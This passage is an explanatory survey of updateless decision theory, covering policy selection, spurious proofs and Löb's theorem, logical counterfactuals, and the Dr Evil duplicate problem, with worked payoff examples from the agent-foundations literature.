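In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and may tell them the same thing or different things. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100. If neither does, they win nothing. Suppose the experimenter picks each instruction by tossing a fair coin. The four policies then pay each player:

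| Policy | Both hear "1" | They hear different numbers | Both hear "2" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Always press 1 | $500 | $100 | $0 | $175 |
| Always press 2 | $0 | $100 | $500 | $175 |
| Disobey | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

UDT1.1 picks "obey" immediately, because it starts by supposing that every run obeys, and the $500 follows from that. Slepnev claimed that UDT1 can't solve this game, even though the game has only one equilibrium. He had in mind a version of UDT1 that looks for proofs. On hearing "press 1", that agent tries to prove a statement such as "if all my runs that hear 'press 1' press 1, I get $500". It can't prove this, because Bob may have heard "press 2", and the statement doesn't specify what runs with that input do.

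The critic thought that UDT1 would obey anyway, unless it expected obeying to make the other player less likely to obey. The payoffs support the critic, at least for an agent that works with probabilities. If Bob obeys with probability q, obeying is worth 100 + 400q to Alice and disobeying is worth 100q. Obeying therefore pays at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, so Alice would be indifferent even if she were certain that Bob would do the opposite of whatever she did. The game is a problem for an agent that must prove exactly what it will get, but not for one that estimates it. Slepnev accepted that the difference between the theories might become less clear once M uses probabilities.

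He also described a variant of Dai's game in which both players prefer one of the two winning combinations to the other. This removes the tie, but a proof-seeking UDT1 agent still can't prove what its own output will lead to. An agent that estimates probabilities can also go wrong, for the same reason as in the red and green button example. If it expects the other run to choose its half of the worse combination, it will choose the other half.

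### Why choosing policies does at least as well

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) gives a general argument for choosing policies over acts. It begins with a case of blackmail in which a researcher can read an agent's source code and predict perfectly what it will do. She has written a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

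A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so she releases the virus. An agent that chooses among policies refuses to pay. A policy of paying if the virus appears would cost it $100 million, while a policy of refusing costs it nothing because the virus never appears.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent using policy selection can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but an agent that conditions on its observations can't always act as if it were choosing a policy. We can put this as a short proof. Any method of choosing acts one at a time produces some policy g. An agent that compares all policies considers g too, so the policy f* it selects satisfies EU(f*) ≥ EU(g).

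UDT1 and UDT1.1 give the same answer in the blackmail case. A UDT1 agent given the input "virus released" also finds that paying costs $100 million and refusing costs nothing, because it still considers the worlds where the virus never appears. But the inequality also applies to UDT1, which can fall short in the case of the red and green buttons.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Soares and Fallenstein state that they take the sets of possible actions and observations as given. The comparison also uses the probabilities the agent held before any input arrived, so someone who thinks the agent should update can accept the inequality and deny that it matters. Finally, M must be accurate about what each policy would lead to, including policies the program doesn't implement.

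Another assumption is that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it decides. If a predictor fined every agent that compared policies, those agents could do worse than agents that chose single acts. Demski and colleagues call their version of this condition Policy Fairness and use it to prove that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself.

They nevertheless think UDT1 is the more promising basis for realistic agents, because a powerful agent cannot work out its response to every situation in one calculation and has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. An agent with two possible outputs and ten possible inputs has 1,024 policies. If it instead decides between the two outputs after twenty yes-or-no observations, it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the number of its policies has more than 315,000 digits.

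To show that a UDT1 agent wouldn't want to rewrite itself either, Demski and colleagues first add a condition called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must rate each of that policy's acts, taken singly, at least as highly as its own act on the same input. The agent that presses red twice violates this condition, because pressing green both times is the better policy but the agent rates each green press below a red one. They admit that the condition is a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", and then replace it with several more specific ones.

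Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote to their FDT paper that they also prefer a version that compares policies, though the difference doesn't affect the cases in that paper.

### Choosing for duplicates that know different things

Comparing policies doesn't by itself let an agent choose for its duplicates. Soares and Fallenstein show this with another blackmail case, in which the researcher makes her prediction from the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and could rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent that chooses among policies still pays, because it treats the copy in the researcher's prediction as causally separate from itself and so concludes that its policy can't change what she predicts. An agent chooses for its duplicates only if its counterfactuals also change the output of every run of its program.

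UDT1 includes this second idea, but an agent following it affects what duplicates with different memories do only through whatever logical correlation its mathematical intuition finds. UDT1.1 applies the idea to the whole policy, so an agent following it chooses for all its duplicates at once, whatever they remember, and may give each a different act. For the two shopkeepers, one of whom hears a car door slam, the options include robbing both tills, robbing neither, and robbing a till only after hearing a car door. A policy also specifies an act for inputs that contain invented memories, but it is harder to say whether the same choice covers those duplicates in any sense that matters.

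The duplicates can follow a common policy without communicating because each works out the same f*. This requires them to have the same program, utility function and way of breaking ties. Dai described his correction as straightforward when every agent already has the same source code and preferences. The duplicates must also use the same weights for the possible worlds, which they do because none of them updates on its input. If each updated first, they could rate the policies differently and choose different ones. No duplicate could raise the expected total by departing from f* on its own input, since the result would be another policy, and f* is already the best.

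How much the duplicates' decisions bear on each other depends on the world they are in. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which every possible bias of Omega's coin is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses before the real one. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and the prize on tails is $100.

If ten demonstration tosses all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten tosses, paying brings in 1/12 × $100 = $8.33 on average and costs 11/12 × $10 = $9.17, so the best policy is to refuse after ten heads. After nine heads and one tail, the probability of heads is 10/12. Paying then brings in $16.67 on average and costs $8.33, so the same policy is to pay in that case. Duplicates that saw these different tosses therefore act differently,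 and neither's choice affects what the other gets.

Suppose instead that Omega hands over the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the tosses it might have seen. Ten heads in a row has a probability of 1/11, so paying after seeing them raises the agent's chance of the prize by 1/11 in every world where the real toss lands tails. Half of all worlds are like that, so the increase is worth 1/2 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55. Paying costs an average of 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83. The agent that saw ten heads should therefore pay, although in more than 98 per cent of the cases where the real toss lands tails, the agent that stands to collect the prize saw something else.

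## How can an agent suppose that its own program gives an output it does not give?

The calculations so far compare what would follow from different outputs of S. But S is deterministic, so it returns only one output on a given input, and which one it returns is a mathematical fact, like 123 × 456 = 56,088. To work out what would follow from any other output, the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a counterpossible, and decision theorists often call it a logical counterfactual.

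In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, which is called the principle of explosion. Suppose S in fact returns 5, and we add the claim that it returns 10. Then 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5, dividing by 5 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by any number n gives 0 = n. Every number then equals every other, so we can prove both that returning 10 earns the agent nothing and that it earns a million dollars.

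Some suppositions of this kind still seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, mention the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can check their solutions quickly. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if the conjecture were false, and that reasoning would still seem right after someone proved it true. But formal logic gives us no reason to prefer this conclusion to the claim that encryption would be fine.

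### Searching for proofs

In proof-based UDT, the agent reasons about its output before it knows what the output is. For each act a, the agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if S returns a, the payoff is u". When it has a proof for every act, it takes the act with the highest u. This "if" is the one used in mathematical logic, where "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The statement is therefore true whenever p is false.

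In Newcomb's problem, the agent can read the world program and prove, without looking inside S, that the payoff is $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if S returns "two boxes". The agent doesn't need to be told where its duplicates are, because a proof about the payoff has to account for every place the world program runs S, even in disguised form.

### How a valid proof can lead to the $5

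Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show how the method can fail. The world program pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent can read this program and its own, and it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if S returns 5, the payoff is x, and if S returns 10, the payoff is y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although we would expect it to take the $10.

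The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough to express statements about programs and about its own proofs. Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the statement "if S returns 5, the payoff is $5, and if S returns 10, the payoff is $0". The argument then runs as follows:

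1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. Since $5 is more than $0, S returns 5.
3. The payoff is then $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. S does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, since steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove P.
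7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although none of its steps contains a mistake. The agent correctly proves that it gets $0 if it takes the $10, but this is true only because it takes the $5 instead. Further thought won't help the agent, because the statement it proved is true.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the trap to a simpler case. An agent can drink coffee, which is worth 1, or kill itself, which is worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Because a proof that it will kill itself would make it do so, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. This version makes it easier to see the fault, which is that the agent treats a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it.

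Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased their example by having the agent take the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent could search for any proofs about the two payoffs, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. It would take the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if we replace the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the genuine proofs get much longer than before while the spurious ones barely change in length, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

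*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that such an agent is misled by the spurious proof only if it can prove that it would find that proof before the genuine one, which requires knowing the order in which it searches. If the argument worked without that knowledge, it would work equally well for the $10, and the agent could prove that it takes each bill and not the other.

A spurious proof can also come from someone else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that accepts a proof as part of its input. If the proof is valid and shows that an act is best, the agent takes that act. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself. A malicious supplier can give the agent a proof that is valid only because the agent will act on it.

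### Acting against any proof of what it will do

In Nesov's repair, the agent checks, before it looks at payoffs, whether its formal system proves that it will not take some particular act. If it finds such a proof, it takes that act immediately. People who work on UDT call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

The agent never has to carry out this threat if its formal system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements. If the system proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, so it can't prove "if S returns 10, the payoff is $0" merely by first proving that S doesn't return 10.

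*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) uses the rule to show that an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The system proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If it could also prove that taking one box pays $42, it could prove that S does not return "one box", because the two payoffs contradict each other. The agent would then return "one box" at once, and the system would be unsound. So a sound system proves only one payoff for each act, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000.

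Benson-Tilsen showed that the agent can get the same protection from the order of its search. If it first looks for a proof that the $5 pays $5 and that the $10 pays $0, and it knows this order, it takes the $5. If it instead starts with the highest possible payoff for both bills, it takes the $10, because a proof that it won't take the $10 would let it prove that the $10 pays the maximum, and it would then take the $10. He proved that, for simple agents of this kind, starting with the highest payoff is the only order that guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are.

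The repair requires an oracle that can determine whether any given statement has a proof, and no computer can do this for every statement. Benson-Tilsen adds that Slepnev's agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The agent is also stuck if the system proves no payoff for some act. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one contributor called the prisoner's dilemma trivial for players with identical programs and payoffs and moderately difficult for players with different programs. The contributor wrote that "we have no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs.

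### Two attempts at a definition

The chicken rule protects an agent from proofs about itself, but it doesn't define a correct logical counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein looked at two possible definitions.

An agent can use a graph, as FDT does, with a node for the output of its program. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, changing that node changes both twins' acts.

To draw this graph, the agent has to recognise when another physical process runs its program, even if someone has rewritten the program in a different programming language or deliberately obscured it. It also has to account for imperfect copies. If an opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's node must depend on both the agent's program and a source of randomness.

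Even with the right nodes, it isn't clear which should change together. If we set the node for 123 × 456 to 56,089, the node for 456 × 123 should presumably change too, but it isn't clear whether the node for 123 × 457, which ought to be 123 larger, should also change. The same question arises for a program that predicts the agent from an imperfect model, and for one whose output correlates with the agent's although its code never refers to the agent. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the method needs an account of how changing one logical fact affects another, even though it was supposed to provide that account.

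Their other definition goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks every act for a proof that the act leads to that outcome. The first act with such a proof counts as the best. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Against an identical opponent, neither act provably leads to 3, but cooperating provably leads to 2, so the definition picks cooperation. An agent that decides this way gets the best outcome it can prove attainable, because the search starts with the best outcome.

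The procedure fails when we use it to judge other programs. Suppose a program's options are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. It should have returned High. But Peano arithmetic can prove that the program doesn't return Med, so it can also prove that returning Med leads to a payoff of 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it picks Med as the best act. The definition also gives no answer when chance affects the outcome or when the necessary proofs don't exist.

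A reader of Slepnev's post suggested using proof length to exclude spurious statements. The agent would ignore "if p then q" whenever the shortest way to prove it is to show that p is false or that q is true regardless. The reply was that a malicious change to the formal system can make genuine proofs longer than spurious ones, which would bring the problem back.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a different kind of difficulty. An agent chooses between act 1, which yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2, which yields 5. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 yields 10. Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that act 1 would yield 10.

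Suppose that the agent takes act 1. Then Peano arithmetic must prove that act 1 pays 10. It can also prove that the agent takes act 1, so it proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes act 1, the payoff is 0. Peano arithmetic can carry out this short argument without first proving that the agent won't take act 1, which it cannot prove if it is consistent. A test based on proof length would therefore accept the payoff of 0, although intuitively the payoff would not have been 0.

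### Using probabilities instead of proofs

Dai prefers to have the agent condition on its output under logical uncertainty, which avoids the explosion as long as the agent stays unsure of what it will return. But although a positive probability guarantees that the conditional expectation exists, that expectation may still not be sensible.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would therefore be a sign of damage, so the agent expects trouble if it goes right. It goes left for that reason alone, even though the right path might be much better. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent that would take the best act only if a cosmic ray struck it. When it supposes that it takes that act, it also supposes that it is faulty, and concludes that it should pay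 a large sum to be reset.

The agent could instead try every act from time to time and learn from the results. It must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it might treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to do this is to take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which is much like the chicken rule.

But experiments show what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. An occasional random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly matters. The interviewer would, however, reject an applicant whose policy was to steal.

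Duplicates have the same difficulty. Suppose that two twins normally cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for $1,000,000 each, and that each independently defects 1 per cent of the time as an experiment. When one defects, the other still cooperates 99 per cent of the time, so defecting earns an average of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. Cooperating earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The twins would learn that defecting pays $1,000 more, which is the CDT answer. They would learn the UDT answer only if their experiments always coincided. A contributor to the discussion of Slepnev's post made the same point about random deviations in general, and thought it unrealistic to expect copies to deviate together.

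### The happy dance problem

An updateless agent also has to suppose how it would respond to inputs it may never receive. Demski's happy dance problem shows that such suppositions are hard to define even without self-reference or uncertainty about mathematics.

An agent may or may not receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Suppose the money is worth $1,000 and the embarrassment costs $100, and the agent starts with these probabilities:

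| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Money and a dance | 0.4 | $900 |
| Money and no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |

The dance has no effect on whether the money arrives, so the agent should plan not to dance. To work this out, it has to condition on each policy. The obvious way to express the policy of dancing is "if I get the money, I dance", with the "if" of mathematical logic. Conditioning on this rules out only the case where the agent gets the money and doesn't dance, so the expected value is 0.4 × $900 / 0.9 = $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out only the case where it gets the money and dances, so the expected value is 0.1 × $1,000 / 0.6 = $166.67.

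The agent therefore decides to dance. It expected to dance if it got the money, so ruling out the dance removes most of the cases in which it gets money. It treats refusing to dance as evidence that it won't get the money, although the two are unrelated.

One correction keeps the probability of the money at 0.5 and sets only the probability of dancing given the money to 1 or 0. This correctly values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500. But the correction fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the small one when it sees that the large one is full. In that problem, the agent's policy should change the probability that the money is present, but the correction holds that probability fixed.

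The happy dance problem and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem can have exactly the same table of probabilities for what the agent sees and does, so the table isn't enough to determine what follows from a policy. Demski's suggested solution adds a separate statement to the agent's beliefs, "if the money appeared, the program would dance", which can be true or false even in worlds where no money appears. In the happy dance problem, this statement isn't correlated with the money, so the agent gets the right answer. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the corresponding statement is correlated with the money because Omega has examined the program.

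Demski admitted that it isn't clear where the agent's beliefs about this correlation should come from. Dai replied that his original notation could already express the new statement as S("money") = "dance", a mathematical statement about what the program returns on that input. He expected the correlation to come from the part of Omega's computation that analyses S, but called this a guess about what a correct theory of logical uncertainty would imply.

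### Supposing different source code

Jessica Taylor argued that logical counterfactuals are the wrong thing to look for. She imagined a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. If the robot still thinks it could have taken action Y, it seems committed to a possible world in which A returns Y. That world is incoherent, so reasoning about it will eventually reach a contradiction. Taylor proposed two ways to avoid this contradiction.

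The first, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the agent is uncertain what it will do, it can use the same kind of "if" statements as proof-based UDT. Once it knows its act, every such statement about the alternatives becomes trivially true. Taylor saw it as a drawback that two agents who know different things may disagree about whether an act was good, with no fact to settle the disagreement. The agent also remains vulnerable to spurious proofs.

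Demski objected that the happy dance problem shows that an updateless agent shouldn't condition on these "if" statements. The agent could condition on S("money") = "dance" instead. But that statement can be true or false even when no money appears, so an agent that uses it accepts that there is a fact about what it would have done, and the nonrealist denies that there are such facts.

Taylor came to prefer her second proposal, in which the source code depends on the policy. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken action Y, it would have had different code, say B, and would have read B when it examined itself. This supposition is false but contains no contradiction. An agent that supposes taking the $10 also supposes that its code is not A, so a spurious proof that code A takes the $5 gives it no reason to think the $10 is worthless.

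Demski replied that this only moves the problem further back. If the code had been B, the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepted that the differences would extend back in time to a different random event, different starting conditions or different laws of physics.

Demski then asked what the resulting world would be like. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world in which its programmers built something that goes right despite that whole history. The most probable such world might be very different from the real one. For example, going right might pay 100 there, which would lead the agent to go right in the real world, where it pays 5.

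Taylor answered that the alternative is even stranger. If an agent goes right when left is obviously better, Taylor argued, we should conclude that the agent isn't a perfect maximiser, rather than that a perfect maximiser would go right. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail in the way he had described.

A commenter proposed changing as little as possible, so that the supposed code A′ is like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this was one way to carry out her idea. The proposal doesn't specify what a duplicate would do. If the change affects only the agent's own machine, the duplicate still runs A, and the agent gets the CDT answer. If the programmer who wrote the code for both machines made the change, the duplicate runs A′ as well. Which supposition is right depends on how the two machines came to have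 the same code.

### Mathematical facts as evidence

Taylor intended her agent to be updateless about its observations but to use everything it knows about mathematics. An agent could also be updateless about mathematics. Suppose in counterfactual mugging Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, and asks for money if the digit is even. An agent that calculates the digit and then refuses to pay is updating on the result. To pay, the agent has to act on the 50% probability it gave to the digit being even before calculating it.

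Demski and colleagues explain why it is hard to extend updateless choice in this way. They start from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that nobody can easily exploit the agent by betting against it. The earliest probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent hasn't yet had time to think. An agent that does what it would have committed to at that point is therefore following nearly arbitrary judgments.

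Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it has calculated unless it has a good reason not to. With Omega's demonstration tosses, whether the agent should take the tosses into account depended on whether Omega did. For calculations, however, nobody has clearly defined what counts as an observation. Further thought changes the agent's beliefs even when it has seen nothing new. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire list of probabilities as its input, but a statement that describes the whole list is longer than any statement on it. An unpublished construction by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat addresses this problem of length. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would make UDT1 workable for such an agent, but they have not proved it.

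### What the 2025 theorems assume

The results in the main part of their paper set these difficulties aside. Each theorem shows that an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself:

| Theory | What the agent conditions on | What the theorem assumes |
|---|---|---|
| UDT1.1 | Its program follows a certain whole policy | Policy Fairness |
| UDT1 | Its program returns a certain act on the observation received | Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination |
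| UDT1 | The same | Five narrower conditions, set out below |

With the five conditions, the last theorem does not have to assume that the agent's own decisions are good. Under Limited Self-Modification, a rewrite can change the agent's response to only one other observation and cannot force further rewrites. Fine-Grained Fairness requires the rewrite and a harmless imitation of it to be equally good if the agent was already going to respond to that observation in the way the rewrite would have forced.

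Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it follows UDT1 but need not know which acts UDT1 will pick. Under Action Coordination, it is certain that the act that looks best for one observation alone is also part of the best combination of acts. This assumption excludes cases like the red and green buttons.

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding of the five. It requires the agent to expect its future choice to be at least as good as the best choice it could name now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results "mathematical sketches".

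None of the theorems shows how to work out what would follow if S returned an output it does not return. They treat "my program returns this act" as a sentence in the agent's own language and assume that the agent can sensibly condition on it. That assumption is reasonable while the agent doesn't know its own policy, but it takes for granted the probabilities that the graph and proof methods were meant to supply.

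Later work has addressed the assumptions about the agent's knowledge. In the *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace Faith in Joint Argmax with a weaker condition, which lets the agent underestimate its later choice as long as the average error shrinks to zero as it learns. Even if its proof is correct, the result makes the agent's trust in itself more realistic but does not define the counterfactual. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he has also shifted his focus from perfecting decision theory to trust between agents that do update on what they learn.

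### Identical and similar runs

The missing definition matters less when two machines run the same program S on the same input X, because "S returns Y on X" is then a single statement about both of them. Supposing that it is true doesn't require a theory of how one mathematical fact affects another, since only one fact has changed. The twin prisoner's dilemma is such a case, so the graph and proof methods both handle it.

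If the second machine runs S on a different input X′, its output is a separate mathematical fact, so supposing that S returns Y on X doesn't determine what S returns on X′. A UDT1.1 agent avoids this problem by supposing a whole policy, which specifies both outputs. But supposing both outputs together doesn't show that one brings about the other.

It is harder to say what happens to a different program S′ that always agrees with S, even on the same input. We may have a proof that the two programs agree, but we also have, or could find, a proof that S doesn't return Y. To suppose that S does return Y, we must already discard the second proof, and logic doesn't require us to keep the first. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies, and that its control over approximate copies falls off sharply as the logical correlation weakens. They ask how that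 would work, and nobody yet has a general answer.

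## Is a duplicate with invented memories covered by the same choice?

Dai's definition counts false memories as input, so if someone builds a duplicate today and gives it all the agent's memories and perceptions, it returns the same output as the agent. It is less clear whether the agent should think it might be the duplicate, or how far the agent's choice determines the duplicate's once their memories differ.

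### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines that Dr Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so he is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr Evil knows that the Force never lies.

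If Dr Evil is sure who he is, the threat concerns somebody else and he can go ahead. The obvious reason for him to be sure is that he remembers growing up as Dr Evil, but Dup remembers this too. Elga compares Dr Evil to a man who wakes twice in one night and, like Sleeping Beauty after tails, forgets the first waking. When the man remembers no earlier waking, he can't conclude that this is the first, because he would remember none the second time either.

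Elga argues that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil. His argument uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in states that neither can tell apart. There are four possibilities, since the coin may have landed heads or tails and the person waking may be Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about how confident that person should be in heads:

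1. It should be 10 per cent, because waking up tells him nothing about the coin.
2. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al, because the researchers duplicate Al either way.
3. It should also be 10 per cent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By claims 2 and 3, "heads and Al" is one ninth as probable as "tails and Al" and one ninth as probable as "tails and duplicate", so the two tails possibilities are equally probable. Tails has probability 0.9, so each gets 0.45. "Heads and Al" then gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and duplicate". The probability of being Al is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

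The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga imagines that before anyone wakes, the researchers put the duplicate into a coma if the coin lands heads and Al if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows exactly what claim 3 describes. If his memories entitled him to believe that he was Al, he could also conclude that the coin had landed heads, despite the 90 per cent chance of tails. Elga thinks this is plainly wrong, as Al could even predict the night before that whoever woke would be relieved to have escaped the coma.

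The general principle is that two positions in the same possible world deserve equal confidence if the agent's experiences and apparent memories would be the same in both. Dr Evil and Dup are in two such positions, so Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender. The principle doesn't imply that we should give even odds to being brains in vats, because that hypothesis usually concerns a different possible world.

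### Making copies to change one's mind

Elga was not entirely comfortable with this result. Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing brains in vats in his base, all in the same mental state as him and all facing torture if they surrendered. With 300 of these brains, he would be one of 302 candidates, and 99 per cent sure of being a brain that would be tortured for surrendering. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that face torture unless they surrender, and Dr Evil with millions more, so the fate of the Earth would depend on who made more brains.

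Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, uses a similar scheme to argue against giving the positions equal confidence. A patient finds a lump that may be cancer. She has 100 copies of herself made, exactly like her except that each copy's lump is certainly harmless. If she then divides her confidence equally, she becomes almost sure that her own lump is harmless, although nobody has examined it.

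Schwarz argues that someone who builds a duplicate of her own brain should stay confident that she is the original. She knew in advance that the duplicate would exist, so nothing she learns when she switches it on gives her a reason to change her mind. If she becomes unsure, she can also make trades that guarantee a loss. For example, on Monday she pays 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she went to school. By Saturday she has a duplicate that only seems to remember school, so she thinks there is only a 50% chance that she went and sells the ticket back for 60 cents.

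This principle implies that Dr Evil should stay sure of who he is and refuse to surrender. Dup, who is in the same state, will be just as sure that he is Dr Evil, and the Force will torture him.

One could try to separate Dr Evil from Dup by counting only genuine memories as evidence. Dr Evil would then have evidence of a villainous childhood and Dup would not, even though neither could tell whether his memories were genuine. Schwarz tests this idea with three chests, one of which contains a treasure. An experimenter opens the red chest in front of an agent on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If the agent sees the treasure, the experimenter replaces that memory overnight with one of an empty chest. So on Wednesday the agent always remembers two empty chests.

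If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine and the agent should be nearly certain of blue. If it is in the red or green chest, only one memory is genuine, and that memory rules out one chest. This leaves even odds between blue and the chest whose contents the experimenter hid. The agent's confidence in blue therefore rises from one third to at least one half, wherever the treasure is. Schwarz thinks the agent should ignore the memories and stay at one third.

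An updateless agent does not have to sort genuine memories from false ones before it bets. Suppose that on Wednesday someone offers it a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the treasure is in the blue chest. Its program receives the input "two empty chests" in all three worlds, each with weight 1/3, so it declines the ticket, which would lose about 7 cents on average (1/3 × $1 − $0.40). An agent that counted only its genuine memories would buy the ticket every time and win a third of the time.

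### One output for two runs

The same method applies to Dr Evil. He and Dup run the same program on the same input, so there are only two results to compare. If the program returns "surrender", the Earth survives and the Force treats Dup well. If it returns "refuse", Dr Evil destroys the Earth and the Force tortures Dup. Dr Evil doesn't need to know whether he is the original or Dup, since no output would both destroy the Earth and spare Dup.

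This doesn't establish that he should surrender. Before the message arrived, Dr Evil might have said he didn't care what happened to any duplicates. If his utility function gives no weight to Dup's pain, the updateless calculation favours refusing, whereas Elga's Dr Evil surrenders because he fears for himself. His choice covers Dup in either case, but that doesn't settle whether he must care about Dup. The extra brains also make no difference to an updateless Dr Evil unless he cares about them.

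Suppose an original and its duplicate each have a button, and both want the highest combined total. The original gains 10 if it presses, and the duplicate loses 30 if it presses. If their memories are indistinguishable, they receive the same input, so either both press, for a total of −20, or both refrain, for a total of 0. Refraining gives the higher total, so neither should press.

Now give them different memories. The original remembers arriving in a red room and the duplicate remembers arriving in a blue one, though the duplicate has only just come into existence and its memory is false. A UDT1.1 agent, which chooses a whole policy, has four options:

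| On remembering red (original) | On remembering blue (duplicate) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | −20 |
| Press | Refrain | 10 |
| Refrain | Press | −30 |
| Refrain | Refrain | 0 |

The best policy is to press if the agent remembers red and refrain if it remembers blue, which gains 10. The duplicate's memory is false but still useful, because the duplicate can use it to tell which of the two agents it is.

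A difference in memories doesn't help an agent that can't tell which memory belongs to the original. Suppose the experimenter tossed a coin to decide which of the two would remember red. The original then remembers each colour half the time, so pressing when the memory is red is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, and so is pressing when it is blue. The best policy is never to press, as when the memories were identical.

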